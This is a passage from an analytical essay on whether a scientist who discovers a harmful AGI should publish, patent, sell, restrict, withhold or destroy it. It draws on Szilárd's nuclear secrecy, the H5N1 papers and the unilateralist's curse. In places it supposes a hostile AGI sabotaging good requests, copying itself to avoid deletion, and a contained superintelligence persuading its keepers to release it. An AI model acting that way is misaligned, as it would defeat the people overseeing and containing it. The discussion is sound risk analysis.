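Imagining the Digital Future's *Theme 4*, part of a collection of expert views on AI's impact by 2040, describes a similar pattern. A large share of its contributors expected greedy companies, manipulators and autocratic governments to do more of what they already do with digital tools, with greater effect. They said that AI that "goes rogue" was not their first concern.

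This suggests that many experts who hear the Prague question will picture an obedient machine in the wrong hands, and the description of that machine has a logical problem. It doesn't show that the hostile machine is less important, because people find it easier to worry about harms they have already seen, and nobody has seen a hostile AGI.

### Can an obedient AGI be useless for good?

The problem comes from the "general" in artificial general intelligence:

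1. An AGI can do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do.
2. Some of those tasks are good ones, such as working out why a child is ill.
3. An obedient system does any task within its abilities when its user asks.
4. An obedient AGI would therefore work out why the child is ill if a doctor asked it to, so it has at least one good use.

This contradicts the questioner's rule that no good could ever come of the machine. Step 2 is hard to deny, so anyone who wants to keep the rule has to reject step 1 or step 3, or else interpret the rule less strictly.

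Giving up step 1 means that the machine isn't general. A narrow system can come much closer to having only bad uses because it can do so little. One of Langford's drones, fitted with software that finds and kills people, can do nothing else. Even here "no good use" is an exaggeration, since an army defending a city might want the drone. A program that only breaks into hospital computers would also help a hospital find and repair its weak points. In any case, the scientist in the question has discovered an AGI, and neither the drone nor the break-in program is one.

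Rejecting step 3 means supposing that the machine helps the poisoner but refuses the doctor, or gives the doctor an answer that will kill the child. This is possible in principle, since the training that makes models refuse dangerous requests could also make one refuse harmless ones. But a machine that sabotages good requests has harmful aims of its own, so it is a hostile AGI that happens to cooperate with people who want the same things.

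It also matters what the scientist would be publishing, because a choosy machine's refusals are a feature of one trained model. Anyone who had its weights could try to retrain it, and anyone who had the method could train a new model with different preferences. The *method* would be useless for good only if every system anyone built with it turned out hostile, however carefully they trained it. Such a method may exist, but a single scientist would find it very hard to show that a particular method was one, because the claim covers all the ways other people might use the idea, including ways the scientist has not thought of.

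The remaining interpretation of the rule, and the most realistic, is a less strict one in which the machine has good uses but the harm outweighs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people get access to an obedient AGI and that each honest user gains one unit of benefit. Ten of them are attackers, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe that does 10 million units of harm.

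- benefit: about 1,000,000 × 1 = **1 million**
- expected harm: 10 × 1/10 × 10,000,000 = **10 million**

The machine does ten times more harm than good even though nearly everybody uses it well. In another scenario, only 1,000 people get access, and screening has cut the chance that any one of them is an attacker from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million.

- benefit: about 1,000 × 1 = **1,000**
- expected harm: 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 × 10,000,000 = **100**

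The AGI is the same in both cases, but with 1,000 screened users it does more good than harm. On the looser reading, then, the harm depends on the number and character of the people who have the AGI, as well as on what it can do. It also depends on how well honest users can protect everyone else. The one-in-ten chance falls if they can use their own copies to stop most attacks, but those copies will not help much if attacking is easier than defending, as it is when a disease spreads faster than doctors can make a vaccine.

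Even the hostile AGI could conceivably be put to good use. Researchers might study a well-contained one to learn how harmful aims arise in training, much as laboratories keep samples of dangerous viruses to study. The questioner's rule works best as a rule about releasing or running the machine, not about knowing that it exists.

The rule is artificial, but it can reasonably be defended because thought experiments often remove an easy answer to isolate a single question. Here the easy answer was Siegelmann's hope that somebody would find a good use. Without it, the question is whether a scientist's duty to publish has any exceptions, and anyone who answers "Don't publish" accepts that it has at least one.

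If publication can do only harm, almost every view of ethics will oppose it, so the agreement between Beridze and Ó hÉigeartaigh more or less follows from the terms of the question. Their agreement is of little help in deciding whether to publish a discovery that would cure some diseases but also help a few people to spread others.

### Siegelmann's claim that no technology is bad

Siegelmann told Futurism, "I don't think there is a bad technology, but there will be bad people." Philosophers call the general idea the value-neutrality of technology, the view that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself and that praise or blame belongs to whoever uses it.

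This view has much in its favour. A kitchen knife has no intentions, and a court holds the attacker responsible for a stabbing. The same chemistry produces both fertiliser and explosives. Inventors are often wrong about how people will use their inventions, so judging a device by its original purpose can be misleading.

The usual objection is that design makes some uses much easier than others. A speed bump slows down every driver, whatever the driver wants. A grenade can wound everyone within a few metres and has few other uses. Someone who knew nothing about the characters of a public park's visitors could still predict that leaving a thousand grenades there would do more harm than leaving a thousand kitchen knives. The likely harm therefore depends partly on the object, even though responsibility may belong only to people.

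A person can hold both of these positions, believing that only people deserve blame and that some objects should be kept out of most people's hands. The claim that *every* technology has some good use is an even weaker guide to action. It is nearly always true, but it leaves out how often people will find the good use and how bad the other uses are. In its podcast *Navigating AI Safety*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, draws the opposite lesson from history, that every beneficial breakthrough can also cause harm. These generalisations could both be true of the same invention without settling whether to publish it.

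Siegelmann's answer in Prague fits poorly with her own premises. She later told Futurism that what matters is "who has access to the technology and how we use it". Publication gives everybody access, so it is hard to justify on that ground alone. Her conclusion follows only if good users will outweigh bad ones, either because there are many more of them or because they can undo the damage. That may be true of most software, but the questioner's clarification ruled it out for the AGI.

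Beridze held almost the same view of technology. He told Futurism that "AI is not a weapon; AI is a tool", one that people could use for good or bad. But on the panel he reached the opposite conclusion, that the scientist should not publish. The neutrality of technology therefore cannot alone explain why they disagreed about what the scientist should do.

Turchin's grenade raises the same problem from the opposite direction. Robitzski objected that a grenade exists to cause death and destruction no matter who pulls the pin, so a responsible use is hard to imagine. But a soldier who kills with a grenade to stop an attack on a village may also save the village. Most people who accept that wars of self-defence can be just would call that a responsible use. It is also a *good* use, however, so a grenade does not satisfy the questioner's rule. Turchin was describing the realistic case, a machine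 that does more harm than good in most hands, which did not quite answer the question as clarified.

The comparison is also weak because a trained model can be copied, whereas a grenade explodes once and the army can count how many it has left. A trustworthy holder who is briefly careless may let an untrustworthy person get a copy of the model. An army also has a chain of command and military courts to keep soldiers trustworthy. Turchin's answer needs some equivalent of these for AGI, but Futurism does not report that he described one on the panel.

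A more basic reason to doubt that value-neutrality applies here is that the thesis is about tools, which do nothing until somebody uses them. A hostile AGI has aims of its own and acts on them, so the values are not all in the user. Even an obedient model is less neutral than a hammer, because its developers have trained it to prefer some outputs to others. "There is no bad technology" may be true of every machine that existed when Siegelmann said it, but false of the AGI in the question.

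### Could one person discover AGI?

In the question, only one scientist knows about the discovery, and that scientist's decision determines what happens to it. This was a fairly natural way to imagine the arrival of AGI in 2018, because if what was missing was an idea, one person might come up with it. In an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Robitzski (2018) wrote that "we have no idea how to build AGI" and that no approach had proved much better than the others.

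Gordon Worley, a safety researcher who was on the panel as a prize winner, reports in *HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018) that nearly everyone at the conference also agreed that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, lacked some key ingredients for AGI. He concluded that AGI would need new paradigms. Still, the largest group in a poll at the conference expected AGI within five to ten years, according to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018).

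Worley also met a researcher in roughly the position of the imaginary scientist. The researcher had learned that Worley worked on safety and approached him with an idea that he thought would move AI in a dangerous direction. The researcher did not know whether to publish it, keep it secret or do something else. Worley advised him to contact the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Worley was struck that researchers who notice such a danger have no standard procedure to follow.

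Worley made a similar, smaller decision when he chose not to publish his many notes on the talks, in case they sped up the development of AGI. He left the missing ingredients out of his report for the same reason, and tried to include nothing with more than about a 5% chance of giving someone a dangerous idea.

The case of the researcher with the dangerous idea shows that a lone person can face a real decision about whether to publish. But he only thought his idea was dangerous, while the scientist in the Prague question has an AGI and knows that it is evil. In the discussion below Worley's report, a reader doubted that anyone could say which ideas were dangerous in the long run. If the test were whether research helps general AI more than it helps safety, almost all AI research would fail. Worley replied that he only meant ideas that worried the people who had them. He told another reader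 that most of the work at the conference was like research on mortar, which affects whether a bridge is safe, but that it is hard to discuss the bridge's safety with somebody who is only mixing mortar.

A lone discoverer would have serious difficulty knowing that an AGI is hostile, because finding out requires building it, or at least enough of it to see how it behaves. At present that takes a large organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, so a scientist who has seen the finished machine misbehave almost certainly has colleagues who have seen it too. A scientist who is really alone has only a method that nobody has tried at full scale, and can only guess at what it would produce.

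A summary on Futurism's *hlai conference* page describes a panel in Prague of venture capitalists and other specialists in financing AI companies, who agreed that a truly general system would need government investment. Events since then have favoured those who expected AGI to be expensive over those who were waiting for a new paradigm. One of the richest companies in the field used deep learning to build GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the AGI claims of September 2026. It may not be an AGI, and the critics who think something is still missing could be right, but the systems that have come closest did not come from a single researcher's paper.

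The cost of training could fall until one person can afford it. If the cost of a given result falls by the same factor every year, then:

years needed = log(cost today ÷ one person's budget) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose that training an AGI costs $500 million when somebody first manages it, and that a determined individual can spend $50,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000. The yearly factors below are illustrations and not measurements:

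- if the cost halves every year, it takes about **13 years**
- if it falls to a third every year, it takes about **8 years**
- if it falls to a tenth every year, it takes **4 years**

Even at the slowest of these rates, one person could afford to build an AGI within the course of a career. That person would not be its discoverer, because any organisation with $500 million could have built the machine at the start, and others with less money would have followed year by year. A steady fall in cost would let many people copy an AGI, and the lone scientist would be among the last able to do so.

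For one person to be *first*, they would have to find something that the large laboratories have missed, such as a method that needs far less data and computing power than present ones. People learn to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, so such a method may well exist, and whoever found it might be able to test it on ordinary equipment. This scenario is closest to what the Prague question describes, and nobody can say how likely it is.

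A less dramatic route looks more plausible in 2026. Pre-training, the expensive part of the work, is already done for every model whose weights can be downloaded. One person could find a cheap last step that makes such a model much more capable. Small changes around a model can matter a great deal, as the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Such a last step would fit in a short paper, and the scientist could test it before deciding what to do. Others could also find it fairly easily, since everyone starts from the same weights.

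A scientist who claimed to have built an artificial general intelligence alone would have trouble being believed. Mikolov complained to Futurism in 2018 that some people were selling AI before anyone had made it, and that start-ups were presenting systems tuned for one narrow task as great advances. A sensible buyer or official would want to see the machine work, so the scientist would have to show a dangerous system to strangers or give up on convincing them.

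The lone scientist could instead be an employee. One person in a large laboratory may be the first to notice that a new model is hostile, or may understand a crucial method better than anyone else, and for a few hours or days that knowledge is private. But that person is not free to choose between publishing, patenting and silence. Futurism pointed out in 2018 that large companies hire much of the best talent in AI and own what it produces. The employee can tell a manager, the authorities or the press, or say nothing, but the company decides what happens to the model.

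## What publishing, patenting, selling, restricting or withholding would do

The scientist in the Prague question can publish the method, patent it or keep it secret. In its answers, the panel also raised the options of selling it or giving access only to trustworthy people. These options differ in who learns what, how soon, and whether anyone can reverse the choice.

Scientists usually presume that spreading true information does good. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) catalogues exceptions. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be hazardous. So can a general idea without any details, because a capable reader may work out the rest. Even drawing attention to information already in libraries can do harm, because a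 person who wants to cause damage has countless methods to look through, and a public warning about one of them shortens the search.

The weights of a trained AGI are data, and the method for building one is mostly an idea. If the scientist held a press conference and revealed only that the machine existed, rivals would still learn that such a machine is possible and whom to watch.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and he warns that rules restricting information have a history of serving special interests. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, which he considers a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

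### Publishing

A published paper reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask which side gains more. They count only deliberate misuse and protection against it, leaving out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. That is a large omission for most research, but the questioner in the Prague case ruled those benefits out, so their comparison covers nearly all the remaining considerations.

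Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have got it. A state with its own AI laboratories may have little to learn from a paper, and a lone criminal may not understand it. The people who gain most are between these extremes, able to apply the discovery but not to make it themselves. Who gains also depends on what the scientist releases. A strong idea helps expert groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who could not have afforded to train the model.

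Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. They would exclude the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in the field can use it at once.

A paper helps defenders if they learn something new from it, if a remedy exists, and if people can put the remedy in place without too much expense or effort. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. The benefit to defenders can then outweigh the harm from many new attackers.

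Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers already know of a flaw and that publication would raise this to 1,000. A patch takes two weeks to write and then protects 95% of computers. The danger over a year is the number of attackers, times the weeks, times the share of computers still open to attack:

- nobody discloses the flaw: 100 × 52 × 100% = **5,200**
- the discoverer publishes at once: (1,000 × 2 × 100%) + (1,000 × 50 × 5%) = 2,000 + 2,500 = **4,500**
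- the discoverer tells the software's maker first and publishes after two weeks: (100 × 2 × 100%) + (1,000 × 50 × 5%) = 200 + 2,500 = **2,700**

The third figure explains why security researchers generally warn the maker before they warn the public. The second depends heavily on how many attackers publication attracts. If it attracted 2,000, publishing immediately would be worse than silence.

Now suppose the flaw is in a door lock. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key of a large building from one ordinary key. He saw no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Repairs are slow because somebody has to visit every door. If the attackers are the same as before and 10% of buildings change their locks immediately, publication gives 1,000 × 52 × 90% = 46,800, compared with 5,200 for silence.

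Other harms have only a partial remedy, or none. Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still no vaccine for HIV, so a paper on making a virus that is similarly hard to vaccinate against would help attackers more than doctors. The blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anybody build a better bunker. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have obtained money by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. A software update cannot change that habit, and most people would not want to give it up.

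Software that detects AI-made material is of limited help, because an attacker who has it can test fake articles and use only those that pass. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with publishing software flaws. They rely on contrasting examples and do not measure harm, so their conclusion about the direction of the effect is more convincing than any estimate of its size would be.

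Their test needs some adjustment for a hostile AGI, where careless users take the place of attackers. The remedy is then to repair the machine itself. A published account might attract researchers who work out how to do that, but it would also attract people who wrongly believed they already knew.

The case for openness is much stronger for AI in general than for the machine in the question. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects free access to code and ideas to spread useful techniques at little cost and probably speed up research. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, so getting safe self-driving cars even a little sooner would save many lives. Openness also makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this reason when he helped found OpenAI in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse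 was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superpower.

Outsiders may also improve safety. A developer gets constant feedback on its system's performance but much less on its safety, so it can more easily deceive itself about safety. Bostrom thinks outside experts could correct that bias. They may also care more about the public than the developer's staff do, since they have less to gain from the product.

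Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open release in July 2024, when the company published the weights of its largest Llama model. He wrote that outsiders could inspect an open model for faults, and that foreign spies would probably steal a closed one anyway. He also expected governments and large institutions to keep criminals in check, because they could run the same models on far more chips. That last argument holds where more computing power means better protection, as it may when a bank searches its own software for flaws, but it is less persuasive for an attack that has to succeed only once.

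Bostrom worries most that openness would bring competitors closer together near the end of a race to very advanced AI, when the leader might need to stop for six months to make its system safe. For this reason, he thinks sharing code and algorithms becomes more dangerous as the end of the race approaches. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it does not give away too much else.

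As a compromise, the scientist could publish the warning signs and the tests that revealed the hostility, but withhold how to build the machine. The two would be hard to separate, because explaining why training produced harmful aims may require describing how the machine was trained.

### Patenting

Applying for a patent on an evil AGI would normally make the instructions for building it public. The application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, even if they have not yet decided whether to grant the patent. In return for this disclosure, a granted patent gives the inventor the right to sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission. The right generally lasts until 20 years after filing.

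A patent offers little protection against the people the scientist fears. It applies only in the country that grants it, and its owner has to discover the infringement, prove it and find someone to sue. A company with shareholders and a known address might obey. A terrorist organisation would ignore the patent and use the description in it, as would a foreign army whose government would keep the case out of court.

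Governments can prevent publication with a secrecy order. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The office withholds the patent while the order lasts and can renew the order each year. Several thousand such orders are in force. The inventor can claim compensation but risks prison for disclosing the invention. American law also bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, which is about as close as patent law comes to addressing artificial general intelligence.

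A secrecy order keeps the description from the public but lets officials see it, particularly defence officials. That may be sensible if the AGI is hostile, because somebody in authority learns of the danger. If it is obedient, the scientist has in effect offered it to one country's armed forces and lost the right to tell anybody else.

### Szilárd's secret patent and his campaign for silence

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. After 20 rounds of doubling, one reaction would become about a million. He applied for a British patent in 1934.

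Szilárd didn't know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on his nuclear secrecy blog Restricted Data, finds neither a bomb nor a workable reactor in the patent. Its first example passes particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium. That reaction requires bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed, and it would not multiply. An early version named uranium and thorium as candidates, which was much closer to the truth, but Szilárd removed that claim. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* quotes a more generous account, in which his amendments of summer 1934 covered critical mass and the potential for explosives.

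According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilárd warned the British government of a small but real chance that somebody could build explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The War Office refused to keep his patent secret. The Admiralty agreed to do so in February 1936, AI Impacts reports, after Szilárd got a letter of support from F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. The patent office published the text in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

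Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from the secret patent. Weart sees an attempt to control how others used his work, by the only means a scientist then had. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that he thinks Szilárd was trying to bring the idea to military experts who might pay for research, and that Szilárd never expected a patent to stop the Germans. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Grace's study of the case, leaves his intention open and concludes that the patent achieved neither aim. Britain did not fund the research, and a secret patent that did not mention fission could not hold back the chemists in Berlin who discovered it in December 1938.

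In 1935 Szilárd had also proposed to Lindemann that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and suspected that he was after money. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the reactions he was then considering.

The discovery of fission made the danger much more plausible. Szilárd, who had moved to New York by January 1939, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilárd by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

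On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. He said the Americans might soon ask for secrecy and that he would send a telegram if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No telegram came for weeks. The French assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

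Fermi's and Szilárd's groups had meanwhile found the same thing. They finished their papers on the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilárd and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. The idea repelled Fermi, but he agreed to follow the majority, and the journal delayed printing them.

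When the French paper appeared, Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd disagreed, because nobody had yet published the *number* of neutrons released by each fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He and his friends now organised a more careful scheme:

- Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.
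- The journals would not print them until the danger had passed.
- Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington also agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with it. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, joined too, which gave the plan influence over nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

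Joliot's group refused, and Weart found several reasons in their later recollections. They believed in the international fellowship of science, and they thought a bomb was many years off, if possible at all. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, so they doubted other laboratories would keep to it. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that private copies could stay private. Weart suggests they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

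In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but both are well above the one needed to sustain a chain reaction. MIRI concludes that this paper caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. That is a strong claim about what governments would have done without it, since a press release in February had already headlined the possibility of an explosive chain reaction.

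Secrecy worked better once war had begun. According to Weart, the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt, and several of the most useful discoveries of 1940 went unpublished. One was that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists abandoned graphite, a form of carbon, after a faulty measurement, and the American result might have shown them their error. APS News (2024) describes two papers on element 94, now called plutonium, that reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 and appeared only after the war. Before printing them and other withheld work, Tate gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop publication.

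MIRI judges that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein considers the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution to this history. It got physicists thinking about security and gave them their first serious system for reviewing papers before publication, which the government later took over.

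The voluntary scheme of 1939 needed the agreement of everyone who could do the experiment, and it failed when one laboratory refused. Szilárd's reputation was also a problem. He had first raised the alarm over a reaction that couldn't work, and when he was right about fission, some of the people he had to persuade knew him as an eccentric. A scientist who warned about an AGI before anyone could see it run would probably have the same problem.

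### Selling

A scientist who sells the machine lets the buyer decide what happens to it. The buyer can publish it, use it, lock it away or sell it again, and the scientist can influence this only through the contract, which a court would have to enforce.

The price also affects who buys the AGI. In an invented example, two parties want an obedient AGI that is useful only for harm. A charity hopes to lock it away and can raise $50 million. An extortionist sees a 10% chance of collecting $2 billion in ransoms, worth $200 million on average, so he can offer three times as much as the charity and still expect a profit. A scientist who sells to the highest bidder would sell to the extortionist. The public might lose $100 billion, but the future victims would not be at the auction to bid against him. A government could bid on their behalf, and many would, but some would then keep the machine for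 their own use.

If several companies examine a hostile AGI and form different opinions of how dangerous it is, the highest bid will tend to come from the one that most underestimates the danger and so is most confident of controlling it. Economists call this the winner's curse, from auctions of oil fields in which the winner had often overestimated the oil, but with an AGI other people would share the loss.

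Information is also hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. The scientist would have to demonstrate the AGI to several potential buyers, and those who didn't get it would still know that it worked. Even an honest seller can't hand over the only copy, because the seller will remember the method. A large payment would also encourage other researchers to build something just as terrible.

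### Restricting access

Turchin advises a middle course, which is to give a dangerous algorithm only to trustworthy people. Somebody would have to choose those people, get the algorithm to them and stop it from spreading further. Influenza researchers ran into these problems in 2011 and 2012.

The H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The United States government, which had helped fund the research, asked its biosecurity advisory board to review both papers.

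In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general findings, which would alert health officials, and leave out the details that would allow someone to repeat the experiments. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year. In February the participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

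The board reviewed revised versions in late March and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with the methods and mutations included.

The board had several reasons. The revised papers explained the risk more clearly, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's altered virus through the air had not died, though early reports had led many people to think they had. Knowing the mutations could also help health workers check samples from sick birds for signs of danger. And nobody had found a workable way to share the missing details only with those who needed them, including laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks. Export controls and freedom-of-information laws made this difficult. The Dutch government required Fouchier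 to get an export licence before sending the final version of his paper to the journal.

Redacting the H5N1 papers would have given less protection than it seemed to. Even the shortened papers would have shown that the virus could become airborne in mammals, which may have been the most useful fact in them to an attacker. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The board first recommended redaction after the experiments were over and before anyone had set up a system to carry it out.

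An AI model is easier to restrict than a scientific paper, because people can use the model over the internet without getting a copy. Szilárd's cooperating laboratories each had to receive the results themselves, and any laboratory could have leaked them.

Restricted access of this kind suits only an obedient AGI. Researchers who wanted to study a hostile one in isolation would need strong evidence that the isolation would hold. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that could only exchange text with its keepers might persuade them to release it.

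Restriction also gives power to whoever controls the list. Arthur Kantrowitz, in a passage on secrecy and national security that Bostrom quotes, says that knowing deeper secrets brings higher status, so insiders have a personal reason to see publication as a threat. An outside body that reviewed the list would help, but its members would have to know the secret too.

### Withholding or destroying

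Withholding is the only one of these choices that keeps all the others open. A scientist who withholds a finding in March can still publish it in June, but can do little about it once it is published. This is a good reason to withhold at first when the facts are uncertain, but a weaker reason to keep withholding.

A withheld discovery still leaves traces in notebooks, backups, electricity bills and the memories of colleagues. Bostrom considers the movement of staff and interns between companies an important way that AI ideas spread, and a former employee who takes no documents can still remember what worked. A scientist known to hold such knowledge may also become a target for people who want it, or want nobody else to have it.

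Withholding research can also alert rivals to it. In 1942, when censorship was keeping plutonium out of the journals, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A well-known AI researcher who suddenly stopped publishing on a promising subject might give rivals a similar hint.

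Secrecy protects much less once others know that something is possible. Bostrom notes that a demonstration alone can make imitation more likely, because it shows people that the effort will not be wasted. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". It also describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who set out in late 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they learned. They started with an official report, added their own knowledge, and had a manuscript by early 1946, which displeased the War Department.

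The Pennsylvania physicists had a manuscript but no bomb. Ord (2022) lists requirements for the first bombs beyond the basic concepts of fission and the chain reaction, including a major political commitment and the separation of uranium-235 from natural uranium. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the real secret lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacture. According to CERN Courier, scientists in Chicago warned that many nations, and even private groups, could build a bomb if they had the fissionable material.

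AI's nearest equivalent to fissionable material is the computing power needed for a large training run. Rivals who learn of a method still have to obtain that computing power, so keeping the method secret delays them somewhat.

A scientist could also destroy the AGI rather than only keep it secret. If it is hostile and already running, shutting it down and deleting its weights may be the most urgent step, but this works only if no copy exists elsewhere, including any the AGI has made of itself. Deletion also removes the best evidence that the danger was real. Szilárd had trouble persuading people without an experiment to show them, and a scientist who had deleted the AGI would have little to show beyond their own account. A sealed copy would preserve the evidence, but it could be stolen.

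A method is harder to destroy. The scientist can burn the notes but cannot choose to forget the idea, and the same conditions may lead others to it.

The table compares the options for a hostile AGI and for an obedient one that does more harm than good in most hands. If the obedient AGI has no good use, there is no reason to give access even to screened users.

| Option | Hostile AGI | Obedient AGI | Can anyone reverse it? |
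|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method | Warns everyone, but lets any well-funded group build one | Helps attackers who can pay for training; helps defenders only where a defence exists | No |
| Publish the weights | Lets anyone with enough chips start it | Helps poorer attackers as well | No |
| Patent it openly | Same as publishing the method, after a delay | Same, and stops only users who obey courts | Only before the application appears |
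| Patent it under a secrecy order | Alerts one government | Offers it to that government's armed forces | The state can lift the order, but officials have read the description |
| Sell it | Tends to go to the buyer most confident of controlling it | Tends to go to the buyer who expects most from using it | Only if the buyer agrees, and the buyer may have copied it |
| Restrict access | Useful only for study in isolation | Works while screening and security hold | Yes, until the weights leak |
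| Withhold it | Buys time, but a running machine still needs containing | Buys time; notes and staff can leak | Yes, until somebody leaks it |
| Destroy it | Ends the immediate danger if no copies exist | Removes the machine but not the memory of how to build it | Only by paying for the training again |

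## Whether one discoverer's decision can settle the matter

A scientist can decide to keep an AGI secret, but that decision doesn't bind others who make the same discovery. If nine other laboratories have found the same method, it stays secret only if none of them publishes it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one discoverer can release a finding alone, findings are released too often, even if everyone involved wants only the common good. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

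When many parties can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the value of acting tends to decide for everyone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

### How the risk grows with the number of parties

Suppose N parties can each release something whose true value to the world is V, a negative number if the release does harm. Nobody knows V. Each party makes an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, a party stays silent as long as its error is no larger than −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N parties stay silent with probability F(−V)^N, so:

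chance that at least one party releases = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.841.

- one party: 1 − 0.841 = **16%**
- five parties: 1 − 0.841^5 = **58%**
- ten parties: 1 − 0.841^10 = **82%**

Each party judges correctly 84% of the time, but the most optimistic of the ten estimates determines the outcome. If the ten parties acted on the average of their estimates, they would release wrongly in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

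The unilateralist's curse is weaker when the harm is obvious. If an action's true value is three standard deviations below zero, the chance that any of ten parties takes it is about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear case is *The Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Its staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

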